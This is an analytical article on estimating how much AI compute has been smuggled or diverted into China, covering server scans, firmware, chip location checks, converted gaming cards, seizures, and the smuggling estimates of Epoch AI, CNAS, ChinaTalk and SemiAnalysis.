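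Lava cautioned that an internet address in China doesn't prove that the hardware is there, because a proxy or private network could pass on traffic from a machine elsewhere. It added that the finding doesn't establish that anyone broke export rules. Such rerouting is a real possibility, since Chinese companies rent many servers in South-East Asia and may well manage them through a network at home. Still, the address is evidence that the hardware is in China, because machines there normally have Chinese addresses and machines in Malaysia normally don't.

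The scan provides less evidence about who runs the chips. The Information, a technology news outlet, linked the addresses to the state-owned company China Telecom, though Lava's own post doesn't name the carrier. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* refers to "China Telecom's server racks", but the addresses don't establish that the company owns the servers. China Telecom supplies internet connections to a huge number of customers, and any of them could own four servers.

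Lava's two counts of GPUs in China, 4,724 and 1,967, also differ. Help Net Security reports the lower one, along with 5,274 GPUs in the United States and 2,054 in Romania. With the higher count, those three countries would account for the whole sample of about 12,000, leaving none for anywhere else. Lava may have scanned again or assigned the addresses differently. Until it explains the difference, the share of Blackwells among GPUs in China is unreliable, but the existence of the 32 B300s doesn't depend on that share.

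Nvidia didn't deny the finding. It told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor". The percentage seems to be a share of Nvidia's worldwide supply, which the company puts at tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries. Half a per cent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, which could be a large share of China's best hardware.

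Four exposed servers are no use for estimating the total number of Blackwells in China, because a smuggler who takes basic precautions will never appear in a scan like this. For the same reason, even a scan that found none would barely lower the estimates. The unique IDs may be the most valuable part of the data. If Nvidia or a server maker can match them to sales records, it could identify who first bought the chips.

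### Firmware and teardowns

Servers can also expose details of their firmware, the built-in software that runs each component. Lava found 12,096 machines that exposed the models and firmware versions of their high-speed network adapters through a second monitoring tool, Node Exporter. Some also showed the machine's name and the version of its start-up software. One machine exposed enough detail to identify it as a Dell PowerEdge XE9680, the model that an Indian company sent to Russia in 2024.

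Firmware can help date a machine. A server running a version released in June 2026 was working, or at least being serviced, after that release. Dates matter most for Hopper chips, whose legal status depends on when they arrived. But an operator can install new firmware on an old server, so the version shows only when somebody last updated the machine. A warranty date tied to a serial number is better evidence of when it left the factory.

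Taking hardware apart can show who made a chip that its seller calls domestic. Specialist firms open the package and examine the silicon under a microscope, where markings and the size of the circuits can identify the manufacturer. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Opening a server could likewise reveal the American chips that WireScreen found hidden in "domestic" machines for the Chinese military.

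A teardown gives strong evidence about the chip examined but little about quantity. Finding one TSMC die shows that Huawei had some, but its stock could be a thousand or several million. Investigators could estimate the share of foreign dies by opening 50 Ascends bought from different dealers in different months. They would still need a separate estimate of how many Ascends Huawei had sold to work out how many foreign dies those contained.

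### Chips that report their location

Investigators would need fewer of these indirect traces if chips could prove their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a check based on response delays, in which a trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip proves its identity with a built-in mechanism, so that another computer can't answer for it.

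The check works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is some 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone hiding a chip's location can add delay to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow reply could be due to distance, deliberate delay, congestion or an indirect cable route.

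The same arithmetic could test Lava's first caveat. If an exposed B300 server answered a request from a computer in Shanghai within 5 milliseconds, the answer couldn't have come from Malaysia. But without proof of the server's identity, a nearby machine could send stored answers in its place.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay check as highly effective and minimally invasive. They give the same effectiveness rating to on-site inspections and to random return requests, in which the buyer must send back particular chips at short notice. Return requests are simple, and compliance is hard to fake. If a tenth of a buyer's chips have gone to China and the exporter asks for 30 chosen at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one is missing.

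The delay check has a large gap, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Chips can't respond while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is where the alleged diversion in the Super Micro case took place. A smuggled chip would then never respond, which would be suspicious, but honest buyers also have machines in storage, under repair or cut off from the internet for security. The check also does little about chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to let them respond.

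No such system was working publicly by late 2026. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a tool to locate its chips, but Tom's Hardware reported in October that the company had not released it yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location tracking in advanced chips for export. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* still described the bill as "looming".

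China objects to mandatory trackers in chips. The Russian site CNews reported that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20. The headline presents the functions as fact, but the article supports only a suspicion, prompted partly by the American bill. A mandatory tracker could also reduce lawful trade, because Chinese buyers might turn down chips that send data to an American company. Demand for smuggled chips would then rise, and analysts would have fewer legal sales to count.

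## Seized and repurposed hardware

Some claims about hidden compute involve repurposed gaming cards and cryptocurrency mining equipment, or seized servers, rather than smuggled AI chips. These claims usually come with few documents, so it makes sense to ask first whether the hardware could do AI work, and how much compute it would supply if all of it worked.

### What the hardware can do

| Hardware | Example | Memory | H100e each |
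|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip, for comparison | H100 | 80 GB | 1 |
| Gaming card | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 0.42 |
| Gaming card | RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 0.33 |
| Gaming card typical of Ethereum mining | RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 0.12 |
| Bitcoin mining machine | Antminer S19 | None usable | 0 |

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, performs up to 838 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e. If a claim gives a number of cards, the upper bound is one multiplication. For 100,000 RTX 5090s it is

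100,000 × 0.42 = 42,000 H100e

That is about 6% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the compute smuggled into China. The actual contribution would be smaller, because gaming cards have little memory and slow connections, which H100e does not measure.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. It fits on one H100 but needs at least three RTX 5090s, which must exchange data for every word the model produces. H100s in the same server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink at up to 450 GB a second in each direction. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink and uses the server's ordinary expansion slots, which carry about 64 GB a second, a seventh as much. Converted cards are therefore quite good at jobs that fit on one card, such as running a small model or recognising objects in images, but poor at training large models. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip*,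 a Vietnamese article on the conversions, similarly says they can add computing capacity but don't produce the equivalent of a professional AI cluster.

Mining cards are slower still. People mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on graphics cards until September 2022, when it switched to a system that needs no mining, leaving miners with a huge number of used cards. A common one, the RTX 3080, has only 10 GB of memory. It takes about eight of them to match the raw speed of one H100, and those eight draw nearly four times as much electricity. Because mining moves little data, miners also tended to connect each card through a very narrow link, so an AI operator would have to move the cards into machines with faster links. Nvidia also sold some cards only for mining, and these can be worse. The CMP 170HX, for example, has 8 GB of memory and a connection of about 1 GB a second.

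Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI. Their chips calculate only a hash function called SHA-256, and nobody can reprogram them because the function is built into the circuits. Any number of these machines therefore supplies zero H100e.

A Bitcoin mine has things that an AI operator wants, such as a large electricity connection, transformers and cooling. A report that a state turned a mine into an AI data centre may be right about the building. The state would still have to get the AI chips from somewhere else, so the claim needs evidence of purchase or smuggling, like any other.

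### The conversion workshops

In October 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC published footage of workshops taking apart new RTX 5090 cards. Workers remove the coolers, unsolder the graphics chip and memory, and fit both to a new circuit board made for servers. The new card has a blower, a fan that pushes hot air out of the back. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026), a Polish report, explains that only a few standard RTX 5090s fit in one machine because they are often three or four slots wide and release most of their heat inside the case. The converted card is two slots wide.

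According to the Russian report *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), the footage shows hundreds of cards, some in pieces and some being tested after conversion, including models from ASUS, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia itself. The report adds that the memory apparently stays at 32 GB, despite earlier rumours of versions with 64 or 96 GB. The conversion therefore makes the cards easier to pack into a server but does not fix their main weakness, which is limited memory.

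Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* adds that workshops are "probably" converting thousands of cards every day. That is a guess, since the video shows hundreds of cards and doesn't establish how long the workshops took to process them. It is still worth testing because it would matter a great deal if right. At 2,000 cards a day, the least that "thousands" can mean, a year's output would be 730,000 cards, or up to 307,000 H100e, nearly half of Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips. At 300 cards a day, it would be up to about 46,000 H100e.

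The higher rate would be expensive to keep up. Tom's Hardware puts the starting price of custom RTX 5090s in late 2026 at $8,500. At that price, 730,000 cards would cost $6.2 billion, about two and a half times the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The workshops may have bought much of their stock earlier for less, since the card launched at $1,999, but thousands of cards a day for a whole year still seems unlikely.

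Tom's Hardware also links the conversions to the shortage of RTX 5090s in US shops, which is weak evidence. The same article reports that Nvidia had stopped making the card, which would cause a shortage on its own. Nvidia denies this and blames supply constraints, according to the Romanian article *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China*, published by Playtech. In either case, the shortage would look much the same whether the workshops handled 300 cards a day or 3,000.

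The reports on the conversions appeared in at least five languages, but they all describe HKEPC's footage and so count as one source. Playtech, the most careful of them, notes that nobody has independently verified the footage in every detail and that the number of cards, their origin and their destination are unknown. Tom's Hardware gives "data centers or AI labs" as the likely customers, a good inference from the card's design because hardly anyone else needs a narrow card with a loud fan. That inference doesn't establish that the buyers are in China, since a workshop could also sell to server builders abroad.

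Earlier conversions left better physical evidence. Since early 2025, sellers on Chinese marketplaces and eBay have offered RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory, and the American hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus filmed a Chinese repair shop that makes them. Nvidia never sold a 48 GB RTX 4090, so anyone who buys one and opens it can prove that it was rebuilt. Identifying a converted RTX 5090 with the standard 32 GB takes closer inspection, for example of the circuit board and its maker's markings.

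Reported prices are weaker evidence than they seem. Spider's Web lists modified RTX 5090s at $8,500 to $10,000 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card with 96 GB of memory, at about $16,000. The first range is close to the asking prices Playtech reports for ordinary RTX 5090s from resellers on Amazon and Newegg, so it may not describe converted cards at all. If it does, they cost at least $266 per gigabyte of memory, compared with about $167 for the professional card. A buyer who needed memory and could get either would choose the professional card, so demand for converted cards would come from buyers who mostly need raw speed or can't find anything better.

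### Gaming cards in servers and in court

Lava's scan of exposed monitoring tools is evidence that people in China use gaming cards in servers, whether or not a workshop converted them. The scan found 4,724 GPUs at Chinese addresses, including 1,156 RTX 4090s and 160 RTX 4090Ds, a slightly slower version for the Chinese market, The Vanguard USA reports. Together, the two models make up 28% of the GPUs and total about 430 H100e. People who play games at home have little reason to install the tool that revealed these cards.

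The scan provides little evidence about whether these cards arrived illegally. The US has restricted the RTX 4090 since late 2023, so cards bought before then were lawful, and Nvidia designed the 4090D to comply with the rules. Many of the cards may also have been idle, since nearly 60% of GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample showed no activity when scanned.

On 1 October 2026, US federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the California company Earthmade Computer. He is accused of using false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), which names no chip model. But *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on locating chips through mobile networks, lists the A100, H100, RTX 4090 and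 RTX 5090. The headline of Connor's *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (2026) also names the two gaming cards. The paper cites the release and an article in The Register, a technology news site, so its list probably comes from The Register's reading of the indictment.

The alleged conspiracy apparently lasted long enough to involve the RTX 5090, which Nvidia started selling in January 2025. The Justice Department places the scheme in 2023 and 2024, but NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that, according to the charging papers, it continued until at least mid-August, apparently of 2026.

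The best-documented shipment contained no gaming cards. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100s for $7.6 million, about $282,000 each, and a packing list showed them shipping from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China. This is unusually good evidence that about 216 H100s went there, if each server held eight. None of these accounts gives the number of gaming cards.

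The missing breakdown of customers' spending between H100 servers and gaming cards matters for converting the $300 million into compute, because gaming cards supply more raw speed per dollar. At $282,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,060 H100 servers, or 8,500 H100e. If an eight-card RTX 4090 server cost $40,000, the same money would buy 7,500 servers, or about 20,000 H100e. An indictment does not need to include this breakdown. Lui has not been convicted of anything.

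### Russia and the household appliances

The best-known claim about repurposed hardware concerns Russian weapons. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in May 2022 that Ukrainians had reported that captured Russian equipment was full of semiconductors from dishwashers and refrigerators. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that Russia was using such chips to repair its military hardware because it had run out of semiconductors.

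The two statements were probably not independent sources, since both seem to go back to Ukrainian officials. All three parties also wanted sanctions to look effective, and neither speech included a photograph, a part number or a count of the weapons. The original reports could still be true in some cases, since a repair crew without a spare part will take one from wherever it can.

Trade data then seemed to confirm the story. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that Armenia had imported more washing machines from the European Union in eight months than in the previous two years combined. Kazakhstan's imports of European refrigerators had more than tripled, to $21.4 million. The goods could easily have gone on to Russia, which shares a customs union with both countries.

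The refrigerators very likely went on to Russian kitchens. Western appliance makers had stopped supplying Russia, and the EU had banned exports of the more expensive models, so Russian shops needed another supply route. Households replacing their refrigerators would cause the same rise in trade as an army stripping refrigerators for parts. The trade data therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about weapons.

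The amounts also make it implausible that refrigerators are being stripped for chips on a large scale. At $400 each, $21.4 million buys about 53,000 refrigerators. If each contained $5 worth of useful chips, they would yield about $270,000 worth in total. Russian customs recorded almost $300 million of imports of the most important weapons chips in December 2022 alone, about a thousand times as much. Russia has little reason to pull chips out of refrigerators if it can buy them through Hong Kong.

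Weapons recovered from the battlefield also don't show that Russia takes chips from household appliances. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, published a study of 27 disassembled Russian military systems, which contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from US companies. Some were programmable chips and signal processors that dishwashers don't use. Others were ordinary commercial parts, some of which are also used in appliances, and this may be how the story began. Finding the same kind of chip in a weapon and a refrigerator shows only that the two products share a supplier. To prove that the chip came out of a refrigerator, a technician would need more specific evidence, such as an appliance maker's part number, leftover appliance software in its memory, or signs that somebody had unsoldered it from another board.

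Occasional salvage is plausible, but neither the trade figures nor the dissected weapons support the claim that Russia relied on it. Even if Russia had, its AI compute would not have changed. The chip in a washing machine is a microcontroller, a tiny computer that reads sensors and switches motors. A typical one performs perhaps 100 million simple operations a second, so matching one H100 would take about 20 million washing machines. Microcontrollers matter to missiles because missiles also need to read sensors and move fins.

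### What states have seized

Iran has confiscated far more computing equipment than most states, nearly all of it from unlicensed cryptocurrency miners who used subsidised electricity. In January 2021 the state power company said it had seized 45,000 Bitcoin mining machines, which had been using 95 megawatts. That June, police in Tehran took 7,000 more from an abandoned factory. Iranian officials said in early 2023 that courts had ordered many of the machines released to their owners.

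These were Bitcoin machines, so they contributed nothing to Iran's AI compute, whoever ended up with them. But the 95 megawatts they used would run nearly 80,000 H100s, so an analyst who saw only the electricity use might suspect a large AI cluster.

Foreign companies' servers would be more useful to a state than Bitcoin machines. In March 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that officials were worried about a shortage of data storage after Western cloud companies left, and that one option under discussion was to take over departing firms' servers and storage equipment. The report is not evidence that officials did this, and the proposal was meant to address a storage shortage. Ordinary servers have no GPUs, so taking thousands of them would add almost nothing in H100e.

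Russia has taken over other foreign property. In July 2023 it put the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under state management. In 2022 it kept hundreds of aircraft that Russian airlines had leased from abroad. A seizure that large is visible to outsiders, who could list the missing aircraft by registration number. AerCap, the biggest lessor, filed an insurance claim for about $3.5 billion within weeks. Several lessors sued their insurers, and a London court ruled in 2025 that the insurers had to pay.

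A seizure of AI servers should leave similar traces. Suppose a state took 5,000 H100s from a foreign cloud company. At $35,000 each, including the servers, the loss would be $175 million. The company would claim on its insurance and, if publicly traded, would probably have to tell investors. Its customers would notice the machines all going offline at about the same time. Later, the new operator would need spare parts and repairs for machines whose serial numbers the manufacturer had marked as lost.

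If 90% of seizures on this scale became public within a year, a year without reports would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1. An analyst who gave the claim a 10% chance should lower it to about 1%. The 90% is a guess, but the aircraft suggest it is reasonable for large losses by companies with insurers and shareholders.

Some transfers look like seizures but are sales. In 2017 Amazon sold equipment from its Beijing cloud business to its Chinese partner Sinnet for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of cloud infrastructure. Although the law compelled the sale, Amazon was paid, and an analyst should count any chips among that equipment as lawful imports.

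China's own customs officers can also seize hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has ordered them to intercept the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The order is aimed partly at goods that US rules allow. Shipments that officers turn back add nothing to China's total, while those they keep add as much as if they had gone through, but the chips go to the state instead of a private buyer. Many of the "chips" in Chinese customs announcements are ordinary processors. In 2022, officers in Zhuhai caught a woman carrying 202 of them inside a fake pregnancy belly.

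When the owner was breaking the law, the lack of a public complaint is much weaker evidence that no seizure took place. A smuggler who loses 200 servers to the Chinese police can't claim on insurance and won't complain to the American manufacturer he deceived, so the seizure could stay hidden for years. But those servers were already in China, so an estimate that includes them under diversion would count them twice if it also included them under seizure.

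## Estimating the total from partial evidence

Prosecutors, reporters and customs analysts see only part of the trade in smuggled chips. Anyone who wants a total has to guess how much they miss. The simplest method is a formula that scales up the known cases:

total = alleged amount × share that is true and arrived ÷ detection rate

The alleged amount is the total that smugglers diverted, according to indictments and press investigations. The share corrects for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The detection rate is the fraction of all diverted hardware that has become publicly known. If smugglers bring in 400 chips and the public learns about 100 of them, the rate is 25%, and dividing 100 by 0.25 gives the original 400.

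### Epoch AI's cases in the formula

Epoch AI lists diversion cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e. It assumes about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves 225,600. It puts the detection rate at about 25%, but thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

| Detection rate | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 902,400 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, although all three are based on the same cases. In the last row, the total equals the alleged amount because the false allegations and the undetected smuggling happen to cancel out.

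Epoch AI's own model of diversion has a median of about 530,000, well below the 902,400 in the middle row. The main reason is that it also discounts individual cases. Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up nearly 90% of the alleged amount. At the midpoints of the ranges it allows for them (half to all of the Super Micro servers, none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips), the two cases come to about 161,000. The remaining cases add about 30,000, so the formula becomes

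191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 611,000

Similar discounts on the smaller cases probably explain some of the remaining gap. Since 530,000 × 0.25 is about 132,000, the model in effect counts a little under half of the alleged chips as having reached China.

### A detection rate borrowed from tax evasion

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, since that would require knowing the total. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It thinks these are better guides than drug smuggling because a chip smuggler's records can reveal earlier shipments. For example, a prosecutor who gets a smuggler's invoices after customs finds one crate may uncover two years of shipments.

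The comparison with tax may still overstate how much smuggling is detected. Tax authorities receive returns from taxpayers, and often reports from their employers and banks, but there are no such filings for smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) reports that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. At Nvidia, about three dozen of 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. With so few people looking, a detection rate below 25% would not be surprising. On the other hand, AI servers are heavy, expensive and carry serial numbers, and a network that moves a billion dollars' worth of them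 needs many people to keep quiet.

The formula also depends heavily on a few big cases. Without Super Micro and Megaspeed, it gives 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 96,000 H100e. An analyst who used the same assumptions before those two cases became public would have got less than a sixth of the 611,000 above. A detection rate works best when there are many small cases, because luck in finding them averages out. When a few large networks carry most of the trade, each one that reporters miss makes the estimate much too low.

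A newly discovered smuggling case should raise the estimated total only if it is larger than the original estimate led the analyst to expect. Suppose reporters discover in 2027 that smugglers brought in another 10,000 H100e in 2025. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the formula adds 10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 32,000 to the total. But the original estimate already allowed for undetected smuggling, and this case may be part of it. If so, the analyst should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

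Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the rate. Its main text has a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a footnote has 24.5% and 10–60%. The medians are nearly the same, so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate, but it does change the low end of the total. About 153,000 H100e remain after the case discounts and the 80% accuracy, which gives a total of 191,000 at a rate of 80% and 255,000 at 60%.

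### What a simulation adds

Epoch AI doesn't settle on one value for each input. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. Two runs might look like this, with invented values:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (H100e) | 90,000 | 130,000 |
| Megaspeed (H100e) | 20,000 | 100,000 |
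| All other cases (H100e) | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 75% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 15% |
| Total (H100e) | 253,000 | 1,473,000 |

The computer then sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval. For diversion, that interval runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The interval's width comes from the ranges that Epoch AI chose, so running the simulation more times wouldn't narrow it the way interviewing more people narrows a poll's margin of error. If the real detection rate is 5%, the real total could easily lie outside the interval.

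### Counting dealers instead

Epoch AI's other model multiplies the number of dealers advertising restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It follows the method of Grunewald and Fist, whose median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist started from The Wall Street Journal's July 2024 count of about 70 sellers. They thought the true number could be half or double that, and used a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For sales per seller, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. That is close to their median estimate, so most of the result comes from these two guesses.

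The sales range deserves the most doubt. Grunewald and Fist set the bottom of the range at about 200 chips per dealer per year, the average suggested by the press reports they collected. At that rate, 70 dealers would sell only 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of their median estimate. They had good reason to go higher, because reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which total 9,200, but the evidence doesn't show how much higher the range should go.

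The number of dealers is also uncertain. The Journal's reporters were in direct contact with only 25 of the 70. Some dealers never advertise, which makes the count too low. Dealers may also buy from each other, and a chip that passes through three of them would be counted three times if each includes it in its sales.

Grunewald and Fist also looked at 132 online listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. Applying those averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400 chips in stock in December 2024. They call this data patchy and probably unreliable, and the estimate looks too high. If about 140,000 chips arrived during the whole year, dealers are unlikely to have still had almost 100,000 at the end of it. Some sellers were probably advertising chips they hoped to obtain.

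They also considered larger operations, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year through each, and send 40–99% of them to China. They estimated only a 20% chance that this was a major route in 2024, alongside the dealers. If the allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed are even half right, large buyers in Southeast Asia were the main route by 2025.

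In its version of the dealer model, Epoch AI widened the range for the number of dealers in 2025 to 20–200, and allowed individual dealers to sell at rates of up to 40,000 chips a year during the months when the US banned the H20. It also assumed that dealers and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scaled the result up to include the rest. That 82% is in effect another detection rate, and nobody has measured it either.

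A less obvious choice is whether to assume that dealers' sales rise and fall together. With 100 dealers, if the simulation picks one sales figure for all of them, the total can be anything from 20,400 to 1.2 million. If it picks a separate figure for each, large and small dealers average out, and the total usually lands between about 200,000 and 350,000. Epoch AI thought the first range was too wide to be realistic and the second too narrow, so it combined a shared market-wide swing with individual variation. Its median for this model is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

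### Averaging the two models

Epoch AI combined the two models into a headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Although it gave more weight to the diversion model, the combined figure is closer to the dealer model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because each run of the simulation draws one total from each model and averages the two.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose each model says the total is 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million, each with a one-in-three chance. Both medians are 600,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely pairs:

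| Average | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 |
| 450,000 | 2 |
| 600,000 | 1 |
| 750,000 | 2 |
| 900,000 | 2 |
| 1,200,000 | 1 |

The median is now 750,000, higher than in either model, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it. The chance of each extreme has also dropped from one in three to one in nine. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

The narrowing would make sense if the two models' errors were unrelated and so usually offset each other. However, five smuggling cases are on both of Epoch AI's lists. They add up to only about 9,200 H100e, or 3% of the diversion total, but the three biggest are the orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that helped to justify the dealer model's high sales range. The dealer model also draws on the Financial Times' report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in three months of 2025, which may describe some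 of the same servers as the Super Micro indictment. If the smugglers who talked to reporters were boasting, both models' estimates are too high.

A more cautious method is to pick one of the two models at random in each run, with equal probability, and keep its answer. If each model's results follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the high side, this gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The central estimate is similar, but a total below 290,000 is more plausible than the published interval implies.

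The overlap between the two models' intervals is also weak evidence that both models are right. Each interval spans about a factor of ten, so they would probably have overlapped even if one model was badly wrong.

### CNAS, ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis

Three groups have published estimates with enough detail to compare:

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
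| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS and ChinaTalk have different figures for 2024, although both start from about 140,000 chips, a count ChinaTalk took from CNAS. According to Epoch AI, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds were Hoppers and the rest older A100s, which count for about a third of an H100 each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treated nearly all of them as H100s and H200s. The bigger gap is in 2025, when Epoch AI assumed more chips than ChinaTalk (280,000 against 216,000) and a larger share of Blackwells.

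The three estimates are not independent. Epoch AI's dealer model comes from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for 2025. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the dealers' sales, the error affects all three.

The estimates have also changed a lot as new cases appeared. In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Less than two years later, their median for the same year was eleven times higher. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to the Super Micro indictment.

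SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure that seems to come from a different method. In November 2026 it estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, based on its model of where AI chips go after production. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided this by the power rating of a single chip and got about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which is 2.1 million or 3.75 million H100e. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of each server, the factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for data centres cuts this to 1.2 million or 2.2 million H100e. SemiAnalysis published neither the number of chips nor what the power figure includes, so its estimate could be anywhere from about twice to nearly six times Epoch AI's. It may also include chips that arrived in 2026, which Epoch AI's doesn't.

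SemiAnalysis says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. That would be important corroboration if the department had used its own records, but it has not published its analysis.

### Two routes to 2.8 million

Some estimates try to measure all of China's compute, with smuggling as one component. In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two of them on consecutive days. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

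| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first and third rows draw largely on companies' sales figures. The other two are simulations, and they supply more than half the total.

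A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Zakaria estimates 1.36 million H100e from lawful imports and domestic production, and 1.82 million with smuggled chips included. The official figure falls between the two, so we can't tell from it whether the government counts smuggled chips or knows about them.

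In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other inference need about 237,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) running around the clock. Business customers are the largest group, at 50,000 H100e, a figure based on a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e, although there are 300 million of them.

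Chips in use are never busy all the time, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by 55%, which gives 431,000. Training needed another 128,000. Corvino built this figure up from DeepSeek-V3's disclosed 2.8 million GPU-hours, raised by half on the theory that Chinese laboratories understate their compute. Together, inference and training need at least 558,000 H100e. Corvino then divided by 20%, an estimate of the share of all China's AI chips in operation at a given moment:

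558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

The total depends almost entirely on that last step, which multiplies everything before it by five. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino calculates that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. Near 20%, a point changes the total by about 140,000, while going from 10% to 11% lowers it by about half a million.

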